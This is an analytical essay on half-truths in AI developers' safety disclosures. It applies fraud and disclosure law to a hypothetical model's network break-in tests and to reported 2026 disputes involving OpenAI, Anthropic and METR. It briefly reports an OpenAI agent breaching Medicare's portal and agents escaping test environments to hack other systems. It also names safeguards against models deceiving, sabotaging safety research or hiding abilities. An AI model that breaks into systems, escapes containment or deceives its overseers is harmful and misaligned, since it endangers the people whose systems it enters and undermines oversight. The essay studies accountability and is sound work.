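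The system card is a half-truth because it lets readers infer that the model can't break in, when the three successes show that it can. Those successes would matter to a hospital deciding whether to let the model work overnight on its network. If the head of testing wrote both the log and the sentence in the system card, they knew about the successes and knew that the card's readers wouldn't learn of them.

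The summary for the state office looks frank because it gives the number of successes, but it omits that the model succeeded in three of the four day-long set-ups and in none of the others. An official who assumes a 15% success rate will underestimate the danger if the developer's own agents work for days at a time, and the summary is supposed to cover internal use. It is harder to name a decision that the missing pattern would change, because the office does not decide whether the developer may use the model. If the employee who wrote the summary had only a spreadsheet of passes and failures, and the head of testing never saw the summary, then nobody knew both the pattern and what the office had been told. Under the reasoning in the SAIC case, there would then be no fraud.

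The institute has time to try only five set-ups. If the results repeated, five chosen at random from all 20 would have about a 60% chance of including at least one of the three in which the model breaks in, but five chosen from the 16 files have no chance. The missing files therefore affect both what the institute tests and what it tells ministers. Sending the model with no files would have been a pure omission, and the institute would have had to design its own tests.

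The AI Office asked for all the results and received 16 of the 20. That makes the answer incomplete, so the inference hardly matters in the office's case. The EU can fine a developer for negligence, even if the lawyer who sent the answer didn't know about the other four results.

Although the developer has not deceived the private evaluator, it can't treat the evaluator's knowledge as the government's or the public's, because the evaluator works for neither. If the system card added that "an independent evaluator reviewed our full results", the sentence would be true but would reassure people for the wrong reason, much like the valve firm's "The design office has our full test record."

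The filing is accurate because the developer may discover further dangerous capabilities, but "may" suggests that it hasn't found any yet. Whether investors would care depends on how likely the break-ins are to delay the product. A lawyer might have copied the sentence from last year's filing without knowing about the tests, while the chief executive who approved it did know.

### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

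Real disputes are less clear-cut because outsiders rarely have the full log. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, the safety plan that SB 53 now requires OpenAI to follow.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release had broken this law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have introduced these safeguards before the release.

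OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it called the wording "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had written that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests and that its experts had confirmed this. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

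Critics were not persuaded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

In its published safety report, OpenAI explained why it thought this model did not need the safeguards. Someone who read only the framework might well infer that every model rated "high" for cybersecurity would have them, but the report corrects that inference. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether OpenAI followed its own plan.

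The dispute would become one about deception if OpenAI claimed to comply while believing that it did not. By the reasoning in the SuperValu case, that depends on how OpenAI's staff read the framework at the time, even if the wording allows the reading OpenAI now defends. OpenAI gave this reading when it released the model, before the Midas Project complained, which helps its case. Internal messages would hurt its case if they showed that staff had expected to need the safeguards until the model reached "high".

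Another question is whether OpenAI clarified the framework or changed it. If a company can reinterpret its framework at each release, the framework commits it to little. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

OpenAI's spokesperson worded the company's defence with some care, saying that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations, so readers could judge how good the evidence was. It would have been a half-truth to say that the model lacks long-range autonomy without mentioning that there was no definitive test.

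The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No regulator or court is known to have ruled on the allegation.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic and METR disputed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress in its models' capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause.

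In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version Anthropic gave METR added that its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

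METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

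"Not yet by a factor of 2" could mean a factor of 1.3 or 1.97. Readers learn that Anthropic believes it is below the threshold, but not how close it is or that it thinks it might be above. The missing sentence would have removed much of the reassurance, and it would matter to a legislator who treats the threshold as a signal to act. Whoever prepared the public version from the private one presumably had access to both.

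Anthropic has a reasonable defense. The public sentence matched its best estimate, which it thought was, if anything, too high. Reporting a best estimate without the doubts is overconfident, but not the same as trying to mislead. Anthropic also gave METR the private version and allowed it to publish its criticism, which suggests Anthropic was not trying to hide the difference. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

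Nobody has found that Anthropic meant to deceive its readers. But the public had only the firmer sentence for nearly twelve weeks, and the private version shows that Anthropic could have written a better one.

The sentence also left room for confusion about what had to double. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) took it as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. The threshold compares the models' progress with an earlier period. These can give very different numbers, and a company can choose among several accurate ones:

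- Anthropic's staff, polled informally in October, estimated on average that they worked about 12 times faster with the company's best internal model.
- Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, although a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.
- Six weeks before METR's assessment, the system card for the model Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

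If a factor is two, it is literally true to say that it is "at least 1.5". But a reader will usually take this to mean that the speaker has no good evidence for a higher number, as Grice's maxim of quantity predicts.

Anthropic gave investors a different account again in early November, stating in its S-1, the filing a US company makes before it first sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment or see the unredacted version, thought that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

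"May imminently meet" resembles the invented developer's "may discover", but it names the event and warns that it is close. Anthropic also updated the filing before it went public on 19 November, a date reported by the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The August sentence has another weakness. A company can meet this threshold by expecting faster progress, so a statement about its present speed cannot show that it hasn't met the threshold.

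### Marked redactions and unmarked gaps

On 5 November, METR published a second document, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this at the start of the document, quoted Anthropic's reason and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

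A half-truth depends on readers assuming that nothing relevant is missing, and a marked redaction prevents that assumption. Readers still lack the fact, but they don't form a false belief in its place. In the terms used for the valve firm, the mark turns what might have been a half-truth into a pure omission. The institute that received 16 test files had no such warning, so it had no reason to ask for the other four.

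The redaction mark also restores one of the conditions for unravelling, since readers know that the company has the information. This does not justify assuming the worst about every redacted line, because readers cannot tell whether Anthropic removed a fact that would alarm the public or a training method that would interest only its competitors. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

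A marked redaction can still mislead readers if its label misdescribes what was removed. If the hypothetical developer blacked out the three break-ins and wrote "details of test methods removed", readers would think only technical detail was missing. It therefore helps if someone other than the company describes what was removed. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. Even so, METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the sensitive information.

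Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That can reassure readers about this review, but a veto is harder to flag than a redaction, because readers might never know that a vetoed review existed. The reviewers expected METR's future work to have different terms.

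An evaluator can best check a company's redactions if it sees the document with and without them. Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Developers and reviewers should also mark their corrections. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as a negative answer in its February risk report. METR agreed that the risk in question was very low, but only because of later evidence, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. When Anthropic prepared to revise the report, METR published its original review alongside its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which accounted for the expected changes. If both organizations had quietly replaced their documents, later readers would not have known that there had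 been a problem.

Redaction marks have already helped one group of politicians know what evidence to ask for, although they did not get it. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December that it could not provide the missing material, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December.

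In August Anthropic disclosed a gap in its safeguards against biological weapons. In May 2025 it had first released models with classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone build such a weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not cover 133 million chats with contractors over the next eleven months. Outsiders who had read about the safeguards in 2025 would probably have assumed that they covered everyone, and could hardly have discovered the gap themselves. Whether Anthropic should have corrected that assumption sooner depends on when its staff discovered the gap.

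Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, took some comfort from how much bad news Anthropic had volunteered in August, provided that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it". An evaluator can partly test that condition by asking questions. Before publishing its results on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR gave the company an "assurance checklist" of questions. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Webber similarly suggests asking a speaker about any other relevant facts. Once asked, a company that hides something would have to lie, though it has no new duty to volunteer information.

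### Good and bad reasons to withhold

Developers have better reasons for secrecy than the valve firm did. In the invented case, the three successful set-ups amount to instructions for making the model break into networks. Publishing them would help criminals, which justifies withholding the tools and prompts. That risk is a weaker reason for withholding the number of successes or the fact that they all took a day, although even the time limit might give an attacker a hint.

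Trade secrets are a more awkward case. Anthropic said that it had removed confidential information from METR's assessment because the information could accelerate other AI developers. Removing it protects Anthropic's business, but anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could also support it on safety grounds. Byrne wrote that the reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Both interpretations could be right. The concern about helping other developers is a much stronger reason not to publish the evidence than not to show it to a committee that doesn't develop AI, though committees sometimes leak.

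Some results are too uncertain to summarise well. METR's main benchmark analysis suggested that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the factor could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Publishing every preliminary figure would confuse people, but uncertainty is a reason to give a range and doesn't justify reporting only the reassuring end.

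Confidentiality can also make a company more candid, as Farrell and Gibbons's model of two audiences predicts. Anthropic gave METR more than METR had expected: scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. Anthropic would probably have shared less if METR could have published everything. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of the assessment, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

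### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

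If OpenAI didn't tell Australia about the breach between June and September, that would be a pure omission, unless it said something else to Australia in those months that was misleading without mention of the breach. If it told other governments or evaluators first, it also disclosed the breach selectively. The breach was plainly relevant to the government's decisions, because officials can't fix a vulnerability or check for stolen records if they don't know a breach happened.

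OpenAI's most reasonable defence would be that it needed time to work out what its agent had done. That could explain some of the delay, but how much of it was OpenAI's fault depends on when its staff understood that the agent had entered the portal. The minor effects are a weaker excuse, because the company could not be sure they were minor without help from the people who ran the system.

The incident also exposed a gap in the reporting rules. SB 53 requires developers to report only a "critical safety incident". The definition covers deaths and injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their own developers in ways that materially increase such a risk. A breach with minor effects would probably fall outside this definition. Even if it qualified, the report would go to California officials, who under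 SB 53 may pass it on but do not have to tell the country concerned.

European regulators may act first. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations would mainly cover how the companies contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption excludes such testing from the AI Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

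An incomplete answer to the Commission's questions during an investigation can lead to a fine even if the original incident broke no rule.

### Where Boeing and Escobar are poor guides

Boeing needed the AEG to make a decision about pilot training, so prosecutors could describe how the missing fact would have changed it. In the United States, no office has to approve a frontier model before its developer releases it. California's emergency office receives summaries, testing institutes give advice and the public reads system cards, but none of them makes a decision like the choice between Level B and Level D training, so materiality is harder to prove. An omitted test result might have influenced many small decisions by customers, legislators and investors without being decisive for any of them.

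Boeing's pilots also dealt with the FAA because the law required the company to, whereas much of what AI developers disclose is voluntary. A developer that offers its model to a testing institute but doesn't mention 4 of the 20 set-ups it had tried could cite Safavian to argue that no rule required it to mention them. That argument would not excuse a false answer. If the institute were part of the US government and asked how many set-ups the developer had tried, a knowingly false answer of "16" could violate section 1001, even if the meeting was voluntary.

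Section 1001 and section 371 protect the federal government, so they would not normally apply to a half-truth told only to METR or to a California state office. Investors can sue under Rule 10b-5 over a misleading statement in a filing. They may therefore have the most familiar legal remedy if a company misdescribes a model's dangers, although they have less professional interest in those dangers than evaluators or regulators do.

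Escobar is also a poor fit. A system card is not a claim for payment, so the False Claims Act does not cover it, whatever it implies.

A federal contract could change that. Suppose an agency pays the invented developer $100,000 a month for its model, and the contract requires the developer to report every successful break-in test. Each invoice describes the service as "model access, tested and reported as the contract requires", but the developer never reports the three successes. Each invoice therefore makes a specific representation that is at best a half-truth. Over a year, the agency pays $1.2 million. If a jury treated the whole amount as the government's loss, the developer would owe triple that amount, $3.6 million, plus penalties. The loss might be much smaller if the agency had got useful work from the model.

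If the agency learned about the break-ins and kept paying, the developer could still argue that the government did not consider them important, as Trinity argued about its guardrails. That argument would be less convincing if the agency had already built its systems around the model and could not easily switch. If the contract and invoices covered only access to a model, a relator would struggle to find any statement about safety tests that the three successful break-ins made misleading.
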